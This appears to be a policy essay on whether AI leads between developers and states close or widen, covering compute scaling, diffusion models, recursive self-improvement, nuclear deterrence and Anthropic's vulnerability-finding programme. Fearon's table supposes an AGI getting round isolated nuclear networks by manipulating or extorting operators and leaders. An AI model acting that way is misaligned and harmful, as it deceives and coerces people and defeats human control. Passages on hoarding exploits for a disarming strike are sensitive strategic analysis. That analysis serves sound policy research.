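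Minitron 4B, by contrast, reached the same level as Flan-UL2 with about a fiftieth of the compute. Shared progress and Nvidia's own techniques contributed about equally to this saving. Secrets therefore seem to matter more for reducing the compute needed to reach a given level of performance than for reaching the highest level, where a company also needs an enormous amount of compute that a rival can't obtain by learning a method.

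The frontier result is less certain than it first appears. The coefficient of 0.789 comes from all 809 models, most of them small. When Mertens and colleagues looked only at the 61 larger models from major developers, it fell to 0.467. At that value, 5,000 times more compute would add 1.7 to the log-odds, about 70 per cent of the improvement. Compute would still be the largest factor, but better methods could account for more of the improvement. The compute figures for many of the largest closed models are also outside estimates, although the pattern remains when Mertens and colleagues exclude those from the least certain source.

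The study is also weakest on the companies with the most valuable secrets. Its estimates for OpenAI and Anthropic are so imprecise that neither company's advantage over small developers is statistically significant. The study leaves out reasoning models such as o1 because the data don't include the compute they use while answering. When Mertens and colleagues added ten of them as a check, scale explained less of the progress at the frontier, though it remained the largest factor. The developer term measures an advantage that stays constant throughout the period. If everyone copied a company's secret after four months, the regression would count most of its effect as shared progress.

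"Secret sauce" in this study also includes using stronger models as teachers, so some of a company's apparent advantage may come from distilling another developer's model.

If compute matters as much as the study suggests, restricting a rival's access to chips could preserve a lead even when the rival's researchers know all the methods. According to Tom's Hardware, in 2026 the US Department of Commerce tightened its rules on Asian data centres that rent advanced chips to Chinese companies. Z.ai reportedly postponed releases because it had less access to such chips.

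### What a lag in months leaves out

yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, gives an example of how a short lag can coexist with a large gap. In June 2026 GLM-5.2 scored 51 on a general index of AI capability, matching a GPT model released 3.4 months earlier. By then the best closed model scored 60. GLM-5.2 had reached the earlier model's level quickly, but the frontier had moved another nine points.

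The size of the gap depends on the speed of progress. If capability doubles every D months and the follower is always L months behind, the leader's capability is

2^(L/D)

times the follower's. With a four-month lag, the leader is twice as capable if capability doubles every four months. If it doubles every two months, the leader is four times as capable.

| Lag | Doubling every 8 months | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 2 months |
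|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 1.4 times | 2 times | 4 times |
| 6 months | 1.7 times | 2.8 times | 8 times |
| 8 months | 2 times | 4 times | 16 times |

If progress speeds up, the capability gap can grow even when the follower stays the same number of months behind. Suppose capability is measured by the length of task a model can complete, and the follower, four months behind, can complete eight-hour tasks. The leader can complete 16-hour tasks if that length doubles every four months, and 32-hour tasks if it doubles every two. This calculation works only for measures that can meaningfully double. An exam score of 80 per cent can't double, and an index score of 60 doesn't mean twice the ability of a score of 30.

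A steady lag can also hide a sharp difference in what the models can do. UK AISI and CAISI found that the leading American models could turn about half of the flaws in ExploitBench into attacks that ran any code the attacker wanted, while Kimi K3 could do this with none. Only the American models would be useful to an attacker who needs such an exploit.

Public comparisons also leave out unreleased models. Epoch AI notes that companies hold some models back for safety, commercial or competitive reasons. Suppose a laboratory uses a model internally for three months before releasing it, and a rival releases an equally good one four months after that. The public lag is four months, but the laboratory had the capability seven months before the rival's release. If the rival also used its model internally for three months before release, the true lag is still four months.

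## Whether an AI lead closes or widens

In 2026 the best open-weight models were roughly four to eight months behind the best closed ones. With a lag of that size, rivals might soon catch up, or the leader might use its models to speed up its research and pull away. People who disagree about which will happen usually disagree about how quickly knowledge spreads between developers and how much a strong model helps to build the next one.

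### The argument that leads are short-lived

Governments that want to win an AI race often argue that safety rules would slow them down. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, the legal scholar Abiri (2025) points out that giving up such rules makes sense only if the extra speed produces a lasting lead. Abiri calls the expectation of a lasting lead the "durable lead assumption" and thinks it is wrong.

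Supporters of the assumption give three main reasons: few rivals can afford data centres that cost billions of dollars, export controls keep the best chips away from some of them, and customers who have built one company's model into their software find it expensive to switch. Abiri answers with figures from Stanford University's AI Index, which end in early 2025.

| Test | Earlier American lead over China | Later American lead |
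|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena, where users choose between two models' answers | 9.3% (January 2024) | 1.7% (February 2025) |
| MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 17.5 points (end of 2023) | 0.3 points (end of 2024) |
| MATH, a set of mathematics problems | 24.3 points (end of 2023) | 1.6 points (end of 2024) |

The gaps narrowed even though the United States had about ten times as much AI computing infrastructure as China and attracted $109 billion of private AI investment in 2024, compared with China's $9.3 billion. Abiri gives several reasons why these resources did not preserve the lead. As computation became cheaper, the cost of training a model as good as OpenAI's GPT-3 fell from $4.6 million in 2020 to $450,000 two years later. Nearly two-thirds of the general-purpose models released in 2023 were open source. Researchers changed jobs often and took their know-how with them. Chinese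 companies responded to export controls by stockpiling chips, using cloud services and learning to train models with less compute.

These figures probably exaggerate how far the gap closed. By the end of 2024 the leading models were close to the maximum MMLU score, which left little room for a gap. Arena ratings have no natural zero, so a lead of 1.7 per cent doesn't show how often users preferred the American model. A tenfold advantage in training compute is also smaller than it sounds, because in the MIT regression it only roughly doubled the odds of a correct answer.

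A "durable lead" can also mean either keeping one particular capability to oneself for years or staying ahead while both sides advance. Abiri's evidence counts strongly against the first, since Chinese developers matched particular American models within months, but less strongly against the second, because American developers were still ahead in late 2026. Abiri accepts that a short lead could be worth a sacrifice if a year of superiority gave a country decisive benefits, but doubts that racing without safeguards would make the country safer.

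### Why cheaper models may catch up

A more general argument for convergence starts from diminishing returns. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) builds on a 2025 paper in which members of the same MIT group asked whether "meek models" would inherit the earth. A meek model comes from a developer that spends the same amount on training compute every year, while a frontier developer's spending grows exponentially. Both benefit from better chips and training methods, so the meek developer's effective compute (compute adjusted for these improvements) keeps growing too.

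Suppose both start with effective compute C₀. Shared progress multiplies it by s each year, and the frontier developer's growing budget multiplies it by a further b. According to a common scaling law, a model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen, is AC^(−α), where A and α are constants. After t years the difference between the two developers' losses is

A(sᵗC₀)^(−α) − A((bs)ᵗC₀)^(−α).

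Both terms shrink towards zero, so their difference does too, even though the frontier developer's advantage in compute, bᵗ, grows without limit.

The conclusion changes if capability is measured by the longest task a model can finish half the time. If a task has many steps and one mistake ruins the result, a model that gets each step wrong with probability e can finish a task of about 0.69/e steps half the time, so halving e doubles that length. Fogelson and colleagues calculate that halving the error rate takes about 90 times as much training compute under one standard scaling law. In this table, shared progress multiplies both developers' effective compute by 90 in each period, and the leader's spending multiplies the leader's compute by another 90.

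| Period | Follower's error rate | Leader's error rate | Difference (points) | Follower's longest task (steps) | Leader's longest task (steps) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8% | 8% | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| 1 | 4% | 2% | 2 | 17 | 34 |
| 2 | 2% | 0.5% | 1.5 | 34 | 138 |
| 3 | 1% | 0.13% | 0.9 | 69 | 554 |
| 4 | 0.5% | 0.03% | 0.5 | 138 | 2,218 |

For the same pair of models, the difference in error rates peaks after one period and then shrinks, while the difference in task length keeps growing. Fogelson and colleagues prove that any measure with an upper limit must eventually converge, as error rates do here. A measure without an upper limit converges only if it grows more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of compute, which is very slow.

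Which measure matters depends on what people want the model to do. A cheap smartphone can beat any human chess champion, so someone who only wants to beat humans gains nothing from a stronger chess program, even though the stronger program would beat the phone. Similarly, an attacker who wants to reproduce a known software flaw needs a model above some fixed level of ability, and followers will eventually have one. But in a direct contest between two states, a small advantage may be enough to win, even if both have excellent models.

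The argument assumes that better chips and methods reach everyone, which Fogelson and colleagues acknowledge is a simplification, since companies keep some methods and data secret. Secrecy would slow the followers down, but they would still converge with the leader on measures that have an upper limit, as long as some progress was shared. That could take a long time, and the gap may grow considerably first, so a government can learn little from the proof about the next five years. The argument also assumes that the follower never increases its budget. Real followers do, which would make convergence come sooner.

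### How long a halted leader stays ahead

In *Agreements Have a Clock*, the economist Gan (2026) asks how long a country could pause its AI development before a rival overtook it. The rival advances through its own research and through diffusion from the leader. In the simplest version of the model, its research adds a fixed amount of capability, a, each month. Diffusion closes a share δ of the gap, G, each month, so it adds more when the rival is further behind. The rival's total monthly gain is a + δG.

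If the leader halts when the gap is G₀, the gap shrinks at the follower's speed:

dG/dt = −(a + δG).

As the gap shrinks, so does the follower's speed. After t months it is (a + δG₀)e^(−δt). The follower draws level when the gap is zero and its speed has fallen to a. Setting these two expressions equal gives the catch-up time,

T = ln(1 + u)/δ, where u = δG₀/a.

Here u is the ratio of diffusion to own research at the moment the leader halts.

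The raw lead is the number of months by which the follower trailed before the halt. If it was keeping pace, it was moving at a + δG₀, so the raw lead is G₀/(a + δG₀), which equals u/[δ(1 + u)]. Dividing the catch-up time by the raw lead gives

T / raw lead = (1 + u) ln(1 + u) / u.

When u is 3.9, the right-hand side is 4.9 × 1.589 ÷ 3.9, or 2.0, so a six-month lead lasts twelve months after the leader stops. This table shows the gap over time in that example, in units of the progress the leader used to make in a month.

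| Months since the leader halted | Gap (units) | Follower's speed (units a month) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.0 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 3.5 | 0.67 |
| 6 | 1.9 | 0.45 |
| 9 | 0.7 | 0.30 |
| 12 | 0 | 0.20 |

The follower closes more than two-thirds of the gap in the first six months. It slows toward the end because it has little left to learn from the leader and has to rely on its own research.

The twelve months are an assumption, however. Gan took both the lead and the catch-up time from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, which estimated a lead of four to eight months and a catch-up time of about twelve. Gan then worked backwards and found that diffusion would have to supply 94 per cent of the follower's progress if the lead is four months, 80 per cent if it is six and 58 per cent if it is eight.

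In Gan's full calibration, the follower's own research speeds up as its compute grows and its models improve, and diffusion closes 10.6 per cent of the gap each month. Diffusion then provides 81 per cent of the follower's initial progress, close to the simpler calculation's result. The agreement doesn't confirm either figure, because both calculations start from the same judgments.

A rough calculation suggests that followers get a lot of help beyond their own research. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months, so a follower with a tenth of the leader's compute has what the leader had about 20 months ago. If it relied only on its own research and was no more efficient than the leader, it should trail by about that long, but measured lags are much shorter. However, the tenfold figure compares two countries' total computing infrastructure in early 2025, so it is a poor guide to what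 any one company uses.

Gan calculates that if followers all start six months behind, those that depend less on diffusion sooner overtake a leader that has stopped. The calculation also covers an agreement under which both countries stop developing more capable models but keep installing chips, until one secretly resumes development.

| Follower | Catch-up if it resumes at once | After a 12-month pause | After a 24-month pause |
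|---|---|---|---|
| 81% of progress from diffusion | 12.0 months | 8.6 months | 5.7 months |
| 41% from diffusion | 7.6 months | 4.6 months | 2.6 months |
| No diffusion, half the leader's compute | 6.0 months | 3.3 months | 1.7 months |
| No diffusion, equal compute | 4.4 months | 2.4 months | 1.2 months |

The catch-up times fall along each row because the follower can use all the chips it installed during the pause. The gap between the two countries' models stays the same, but the leader has less time to respond if the follower breaks the agreement.

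The leader could extend its lead by protecting its secrets, but only modestly. In the full model, halving the diffusion rate lengthens the catch-up time from 12 to 14.9 months. Cutting the speed of the follower's own research by a quarter lengthens it to 13.5 months.

If the leader slows down without stopping, the gap settles at

(v − a)/δ,

where v is the leader's speed. In the simple example, a leader that halves its speed sees the gap fall from 6 units to 2.2 and then stay there. The follower overtakes only if the leader becomes slower than the follower's own research, which adds 0.2 units a month.

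Under the same formula, the gap can grow while the lag barely changes. If the leader doubles its speed while the follower's own research stays the same, the gap grows from 6 units to 13.5. But the leader now covers 13.5 units in 6.8 months, so the measured lag rises by less than a month.

### When AI speeds up AI research

The main argument for a widening lead is that AI can help improve AI. A developer with the best model may do research faster, build an even better model and use that one for the next round of research. The leader is then more capable than its rivals and also improves faster.

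*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) sets out when such feedback can keep progress accelerating. Most of the authors are university economists, and the lead author works at METR, which tests AI models. They focus on algorithmic efficiency, which rises when developers need less training compute to reach a given capability. Better algorithms have cut the training compute needed to match GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, by a factor of 700 in seven years, or about 2.5 a year.

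Two kinds of feedback affect how quickly researchers find further improvements. Existing discoveries can make new ones easier, or harder if researchers have already found the easy ones. Better algorithms also produce more capable AI, which can then help with the research. Cunningham and colleagues express each effect as the percentage change that follows from a 1 per cent change in its cause, and combine them:

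E = (effect of algorithms on discovery) + (effect of algorithms on AI capability) × (effect of AI capability on discovery).

If E is above 1, progress accelerates even when the number of researchers and the amount of compute stay fixed. Suppose the three effects are 0.4, 0.8 and 0.5. E is then 0.4 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.8, and progress slows unless developers add people or chips. If AI became more useful in research and the last effect rose to 0.9, E would be 1.12 and progress would accelerate without additional people or chips. These numbers are invented, but in industries from agriculture to semiconductors the first effect alone has been well below 1.

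The same threshold determines whether a lead closes or widens. Suppose two developers have equal resources and learn nothing from each other. Each improves its algorithmic efficiency, A, at a rate of kA^E, where k is a constant, so its percentage growth rate is kA^(E−1). If E is below 1, the leader's efficiency grows by a smaller percentage than the follower's, and the ratio between them shrinks. If E is above 1, the leader's grows by a larger percentage, and the ratio increases.

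Even then, the lag in months would not have to grow, because a follower with equal resources would repeat the leader's progress a fixed number of months later. The gap in capability could still become large. Gan's model uses a capability index that runs from an AI that automates machine-learning engineering to one that surpasses human scientists in every field. A leader working at full speed takes 15 months to cover the first half of the index and three months to cover the second. When the leader finished, a follower six months behind on the same path would have covered only about 29 per cent of the index.

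To gain months as well, the leader needs something the follower can't match, such as more compute or a best model that it keeps for its own researchers. Releasing the model reduces this second advantage, because rivals can then use it in their own research. But a released model also earns money, which the leader can use to outspend them. Cunningham and colleagues include a loop in which AI raises economic output and the extra income pays for more compute and data.

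The evidence suggests that the feedback is substantial but not yet self-sustaining. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that E would pass 1 if each additional point on the Epoch Capabilities Index raised research productivity by at least 15 per cent. They estimate that the actual increase has been about 9 per cent per point since the arrival of coding agents, AI systems that write and test software. Over ten points, 9 per cent compounds to a factor of 2.4, while 15 per cent would give a factor of 4. If the estimate is right, AI has already made research considerably faster, but developers still need more people or compute to keep progress accelerating.

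Cunningham and colleagues call this a back-of-the-envelope calculation. It relies on reports of how much AI helps engineers, but an engineer who writes code faster won't necessarily make more discoveries. They also find ample evidence that the effect has been growing, so an estimate below the threshold in September 2026 offers little reassurance about later years. They ask AI companies to publish what outsiders can't measure, such as how fast algorithmic efficiency is improving internally and what share of technical advances AI produces.

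Other evidence is mixed. Surveys and benchmarks suggest that AI is increasingly useful for finding better algorithms. But algorithmic progress has historically depended on growing compute, and shortages of electricity or capital could slow that growth. Experiments are another likely bottleneck, because even if AI produced ten times as many promising ideas, researchers would still have to test them on the same chips. Human judgment could also become a bottleneck if AI can do only part of the research.

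Fully automating AI research would not guarantee an explosion in capability either. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good, whose wartime work on Tunny had helped Colossus find wheel patterns, wrote that a machine more intelligent than people could design better machines and that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow. Cunningham and colleagues disagree, because the difficulty of finding improvements could grow faster than the machines' ability to find them. The acceleration might also be limited to narrow abilities, such as making training code more efficient. A leader could then move far ahead on tests of AI research without gaining much in other fields.

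### Leads that rivals can't see

A developer can also increase its lead before anyone knows about it, by speeding up while it holds its newest models back from release.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, analyse this possibility in a model of two firms that have been restraining themselves. Both could advance at a maximum speed of 1, but they have been moving at a slower speed, g, to let safety research keep up. Each firm's internal progress becomes public after a delay of L months. If one firm starts racing, its rival notices nothing for L months and continues at the slower speed. By then the first firm has a lead of

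L(1 − g).

If the delay is six months and the safe speed is half the maximum, the hidden lead equals three months of full-speed progress. The rival can then race too, but it never catches up because both firms have the same maximum speed.

The lead lasts in Fudenberg and Koh's model because the model leaves out diffusion, which would let the rival recover some of the lost ground. It also leaves out feedback from capability to research speed, which could make the lead grow. Secrecy would probably weaken diffusion as well, since nobody outside a company can study or distil an AI model that only its own staff can use. A hidden lead could therefore be harder to erase than a public one of the same size.

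The delay also affects whether the firms restrain themselves at all. Fudenberg and Koh find that when the risk of a shared disaster is moderate, mutual restraint can survive only if the delay is short enough. Independent evaluators inside the companies could shorten it by reporting on progress before release.

### Feedback in wartime codebreaking

Codebreaking had its own feedback loop, since decrypts supplied the cribs for later messages. But reading more messages did little to make the next bombe faster or cheaper to build. Bletchley got more bombes because British factories built them, so much of the growth in its codebreaking capacity came from outside the loop, in Cunningham and colleagues' terms.

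The Germans could also interrupt the loop without knowing it existed, as they did by replacing the weather book in January 1942. An AI developer's research may get harder as it uses up the easier ideas, but a rival can't make the research problems harder in the way the Germans made codebreaking harder by changing a codebook.

Codebreaking also had an upper limit. Once Hut 6 had found a network's key for the day, it could read that network's messages, and ten more bombes would not have helped it read them better. In Fogelson and colleagues' terms, the share of messages read is the sort of measure on which a weaker organisation can eventually catch up. Some uses of AI have no such limit. A laboratory that can automate a month of research may still benefit greatly from a model that can automate a year of it.

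### When each side would be right

Followers should close the gap if most new methods keep reaching them and their compute grows about as fast as the leader's. If a task has a fixed standard, such as exploiting a known flaw, they don't need to match the leader's ability exactly. A leader that stops or slows sharply will also lose ground, although a follower that has depended on methods spreading from others may need longer than its original lag to catch up.

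The leader's advantage in capability should grow if AI research becomes self-sustaining in Cunningham and colleagues' sense and rivals can't use equally good models for their own work. Its lead measured in months will also grow if it has much more compute or can keep its discoveries from spreading. The evidence from 2026 fits a closing lead better than a widening one, because lags were still short and the estimated feedback was below the threshold for self-sustaining research.

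Both sides could also be partly right. Rivals might match every new capability within six months, even as each six-month lead became more valuable than the last.

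## Whether a weaker rival can blunt an AI lead without matching it

The German navy shut Hut 8 out of the U-boat traffic in 1942 by changing its own key, machine and weather book, without building any bombes. A state behind in AI could try something similar by changing whatever the leader's systems act on. It might fix the flaws in its own software, disconnect its military computers from outside networks or move its missiles at random. It would still be behind, but the leader would gain less from its lead.

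This works only if the weaker state can make the change in time and the leader can't quickly find a way round it.

### The wonder weapon and the nuclear-armed rival

In *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, his testimony to a US Senate subcommittee, Mitre (2025) of RAND asked what the government would do if an AI company announced a model that could do the work of a million programmers, each as capable as the top 1 per cent of human ones. The testimony drew on a paper he had written with his colleague Joel Predd about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at a wide range of mental tasks. They warn that AGI might suddenly give one state a decisive "wonder weapon". Mitre's example is a system so good at exploiting flaws in an enemy's computer defences that its owner could launch a "splendid first cyber strike", leaving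 the enemy unable to strike back through cyberspace.

In nuclear strategy, a splendid first strike destroys all the enemy's nuclear weapons at once. The cyber version is more limited, because the enemy could still retaliate with missiles, and Mitre presents it only as a possibility. He also notes that, historically, adopting a military technology well has mattered more than inventing it first. If that holds for AGI, a rival may have longer to respond than the idea of a wonder weapon implies.

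In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the political scientist James Fearon doubts that AGI would give its first owner a decisive military advantage. His reason is that nuclear weapons let a state destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating its army. North Korea has 7 per cent of America's population and a tiny economy, yet its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion. To escape this threat, a leader in AI would have to destroy all of a rival's nuclear weapons before the rival could use them, or build a nearly perfect defence.

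Fearon imagines how AGI might do either and how a rival could respond.

| What the leader's AGI might do | How a rival could respond |
|---|---|
| Break into the computers that control the rival's nuclear weapons | Cut those computers off from outside networks |
| Get round the isolation by manipulating or extorting the people who run the system, or the country's leaders | Fearon isn't sure what anyone could do |
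| Stop every incoming missile | Use other means of delivery, such as small bombs hidden in the leader's country beforehand |
| Detect every attempt to smuggle in a bomb | Fearon gives no countermeasure, but doubts AGI could do this reliably |

Fearon has no answer to an AGI that can control people, but he objects to assuming that AGI will have this power. If AGI could do anything the laws of physics allow, no policy would protect against it, and nobody could trust even their own government with it. But the side with the AI lead might not need mind control to get past an isolated network, because one well-placed insider could be enough, as the Americans learned from Weisband.

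Isolation also can't be complete, because submarines and mobile launchers have to receive orders by radio. Fearon suggests combining strong encryption with printed tables of random codes. If sender and receiver used each entry only once, the tables would be as secure as one-time pads. But people could again be the weak point, as when Soviet printers duplicated pad pages.

Choosing at random protects a state against an opponent that is very good at prediction. Suppose an attacker can take route A, worth 2 points if it is unguarded, or route B, worth 1. The defender can guard only one route, and an attack on a guarded route gains nothing. If the attacker takes A with probability p, it gains an average of 1 − p points when the defender guards A and 2p when the defender guards B. When p is 1/3, the attacker averages 2/3 of a point whichever route the defender guards. If the attacker picks its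 route by rolling a die in private, better forecasting can't help the defender, because it can't predict the roll.

However, randomising can lower the attacker's expected score. Against a defender who guards each route half the time, the attacker could expect a full point by always taking A. Randomising may also stop protecting the attacker once the order goes out and the leader can watch the attack begin.

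Decoys reduce the number of real weapons that an attack destroys. If a rival has 50 missile launchers and 450 convincing decoys, a leader that hits 100 of the 500 at random will destroy about 10 launchers. Decoys become useless if the leader's sensors can tell them from launchers. Fearon cites the RAND researcher Edward Geist, who argues that combining data from many sensors to find every real weapon may be too hard for any computer.

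A disarming strike also has to work against every weapon at once. If the leader has a 99 per cent chance of destroying each of 100 weapons, and the attempts are independent, the chance of destroying them all is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent. Nobody could confirm the 99 per cent beforehand, because no state can rehearse such an attack under real conditions. But cyberattacks on different targets might not be independent. If all 100 launchers ran the same software, the leader could use a single flaw to disable them all.

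The best protection against this is to have several unrelated ways of delivering the weapons. Russia is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo, apparently partly because it was worried about American missile defences. Such countermeasures can preserve deterrence but create new dangers. Somebody could steal a bomb hidden in a foreign city, and a missile that accepts no messages after launch can't be called back.

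Nuclear weapons protect only some of what an AI lead might threaten. Most countries have none, and a country that has them might not risk nuclear war over a small piece of territory. Fearon accepts that AGI could help a state take such territory. He also concedes that if one side could remove every flaw from its own military networks while disabling the other's, its conventional forces could benefit greatly, "at least in the short run". He expects that AGI would favour defence once both sides had it, because attackers have to expose themselves by crossing ground.

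### Preparing for a rival's lead, or threatening to sabotage it

*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes that the United States prepare its countermeasures in advance. In nuclear strategy, riding out an attack means absorbing it and still being able to respond. Frelinger and Mueller want to make the American AI industry and its supporting systems more resilient, and to develop ways of countering an adversary's AI-enabled forces as those forces evolve. Their strategy does not aim to win the race to AGI or to slow it. They think expecting an overwhelming and lasting first-mover advantage is dangerous because it drives an all-out race.

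The United States is ahead in AI now, but it would need these protections if it fell behind. In his spoken testimony, Mitre also urged the government to plan for a Chinese lead. In his own chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Mueller stresses that stability depends on what leaders believe about AGI, so even a perfect countermeasure may not deter an attacker who doesn't know about it.

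In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang propose a more aggressive response that, unlike a cipher change, attacks the leader's capacity directly. If a state sees a rival trying to dominate through AI, they expect that state to sabotage the rival's projects, first with covert cyberattacks and, if necessary, with physical attacks on data centres. They argue that because both sides' projects are vulnerable, the threat of sabotage should deter each from trying to dominate. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM.

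*Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay by a RAND researcher, lists several objections to the idea of deterring a rival's AI progress by threatening to attack it. Neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons, so the threat isn't credible. Intelligence about the other side's progress would probably be too unreliable to justify starting a war, and there is no obvious point at which to attack. A state that reached superintelligence before its rival struck might also be able to block the attack.

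The number of targets matters less if a rival only wants to delay one large project, since a single successful act of sabotage might be enough. Timing is harder to avoid as a problem, because the leading developer can keep its best model secret for months, and a rival might not know that it should act until the leader could already defend itself.

### When a countermeasure comes too late

A leader need not depend on a single weapon. After Hut 8 lost the ability to read Shark, the U-boat cipher, it took ten months to regain it. A general AI system could start looking for a way round a countermeasure as soon as it encountered one, and it could search hundreds of systems at the same time. In Fearon's account the rival usually moves last, but in a real contest the leader could respond again.

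Suppose the leader needs f days to find a new opening in a system and the rival then needs c days to notice and close it. If this repeats, the system is open for

c / (c + f)

of the time. The table applies this to ten systems that open and close independently.

| Days to find an opening | Days to close it | Share of time one system is open | Chance that at least one of ten is open | Chance that all ten are open |
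|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 30 | 33% | 98% | 0.002% |
| 2 | 30 | 94% | Almost 100% | 52% |
| 2 | 2 | 50% | 99.9% | 0.1% |

Finding vulnerabilities faster helps the leader greatly if the rival's repairs stay slow. If the rival speeds up too, how well its repairs protect it depends on what the leader is trying to do. Quick repairs would rarely keep out a spy, who may need only one vulnerable system, but they make it very unlikely that every system will be vulnerable at once, as a disarming strike requires.

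The leader can improve those odds by saving openings without using them, which gives the rival less chance to notice them. The older RAND data suggest that an unused exploit can stay secret for years. The leader could then use everything it had saved on the same day. If the attack destroyed the rival's forces or government, fixing the flaws a week later would not help. The Japanese navy changed its code before Midway, but by then the Americans knew where and when it would attack.

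So the countermeasures that matter most against a sudden attack are already in place when it comes and work without anyone detecting a particular threat. Isolated networks and random choices are examples, as were Enigma's daily key changes. A rival that waits for evidence of an attack has to be faster than the leader. A general system might still get past a standing countermeasure, but its owner would have to risk the country on an untested plan in which every part had to work. Fearon thinks few leaders would take that risk, although he worries more about a leader who fears, in a crisis, that the other side is about to strike.

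### What happened when defenders searched first

In 2026 AI developers began giving selected defenders early access to models that could find software flaws. On 7 April Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, in which about 50 organisations used Claude Mythos Preview to look for flaws in their own software before attackers had comparable tools. OpenAI gave vetted defenders access to a similar model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, on 7 May, according to a newsletter from HaystackID. In June Anthropic added about 150 organisations to its project (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). It expected many other companies to have models of this strength within 6 to 12 months.

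Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update from 22 May, reports that the partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in the first month. Serious flaws are those rated high or critical, the top two severity ratings. Anthropic had also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, in which the model flagged 23,019 possible flaws and rated 6,202 as serious. The next table shows what happened to those.

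| Stage | Number by 22 May 2026 |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws that the model rated serious | 6,202 |
| Checked by people | 1,752 |
| Confirmed as real flaws | 1,587 |
| Confirmed as real and serious | 1,094 |
| Serious flaws reported to the software's maintainers | 530 |
| Serious flaws patched | 75 |

About nine in ten of the flaws the model flagged were real, but fewer than two-thirds of those it rated serious were in fact serious. Far fewer flaws were patched than found, mainly because of the human work required. Staff had to reproduce each flaw, check that nobody had already fixed it and write a report. Volunteers maintain much open-source software, and several asked Anthropic to slow down. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) quotes the dashboard's totals for flaws of every severity as 1,596 reported and 97 patched.

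Anthropic put the average time to patch a serious flaw at two weeks. If that average includes only finished patches, it is too low, because 455 of the 530 flaws were still unpatched. Companies that own their code could move much faster. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, and businesses using a different Anthropic model patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks.

According to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026), partners verified at least 129,000 flaws between April and July, and Anthropic's own scanning had found another 5,500 by October. More than 33,000 of the combined total were serious. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti* adds that the data came from only 33 organisations and that developers had released more than 9,300 patches. If each patch fixed one flaw, developers had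 fixed about 7 per cent of the flaws.

These are Anthropic's own figures, and outsiders can check few of them. The security expert Schneier, in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, calls the data "fishy", criticises the company for withholding details and denies that Mythos is better than other models at finding flaws. Patrick Garrity, a researcher at the security company VulnCheck, compared Anthropic's claims with public records in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026). Of the flaws that both the model and the maintainers had rated, the model rated 91.5 per cent as serious and the maintainers 51.3 per cent.

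His next check, VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), found that Anthropic's public ledger listed 37,966 possible flaws in early November, with only 217 marked as fixed. Since September, it had gained almost 12,000 possible flaws and just 15 fixes. Maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, had rejected 19 of 34 published reports, confirmed six as minor flaws, and not yet assessed the other nine.

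Comparing 217 with 37,966 makes the programme look worse than it was. Humans had not checked most of the 37,966, and the ledger omits the partners' repairs to their own software. It also lagged behind Anthropic's dashboard, which already listed 421 patches in September, when the ledger listed 202. But open-source repairs were slow even by the dashboard's count, which rose by about 90 patches a month between late May and early September. At that rate, maintainers would need more than four years to fix the 5,500 flaws that Anthropic had verified by October.

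Defenders will probably have less time than Anthropic forecast. Its forecast would give them until some time between December 2026 and June 2027. But if open-weight models lagged Mythos Preview by the four to seven months seen on cyber tasks, they would catch up between August and November 2026.

Attackers can also learn from repairs, since anyone can study a patch to find the flaw it fixes. Help Net Security's *Week in review* (2026) describes a Google report on an operation that turned a new patch into a working attack without human involvement. Google also found that a suspected Chinese espionage group had exploited a flaw in a VMware product for more than two months before a fix appeared. Defenders' early access had not prevented this.

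VulnCheck found that attackers had used only 2 of the 442 published flaws it could trace to Anthropic. Garrity takes this as a sign that the flaws weren't very dangerous, but the number would also be low if defenders had fixed dangerous flaws before attackers found them.

### Whether the supply of flaws will run down

A patch stops an attacker from using one flaw but not from finding others. If software contained only a limited number of flaws, though, defenders could eventually fix so many that attackers would have few left to find. Mozilla has argued publicly that AI could end the era of zero-days, according to HotHardware's *Anthropic Project Glasswing Targets Safer AI Agents Before They Go Rogue*.

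The supply of software flaws did not seem to be running low in late 2026. Microsoft fixed an average of about 100 flaws a month in 2025. Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026) reports nearly 1,000 fixes in September 2026, more than 1,400 in October and nearly 1,100 in November, which brought the year's total to over 5,100. One lower month isn't evidence of a decline, and more fixes could mean either that a finite backlog is shrinking or that better tools keep revealing more flaws.

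Firefox provides evidence that better AI models find flaws that earlier ones miss. Mozilla searched version 148 with Claude Opus 4.6, and Mythos Preview later helped it find more than ten times as many flaws in version 150. The two versions were almost the same, so most of those flaws were probably already in version 148. A defender who has found every flaw that today's model can find may therefore still be exposed to an attacker using next year's model.

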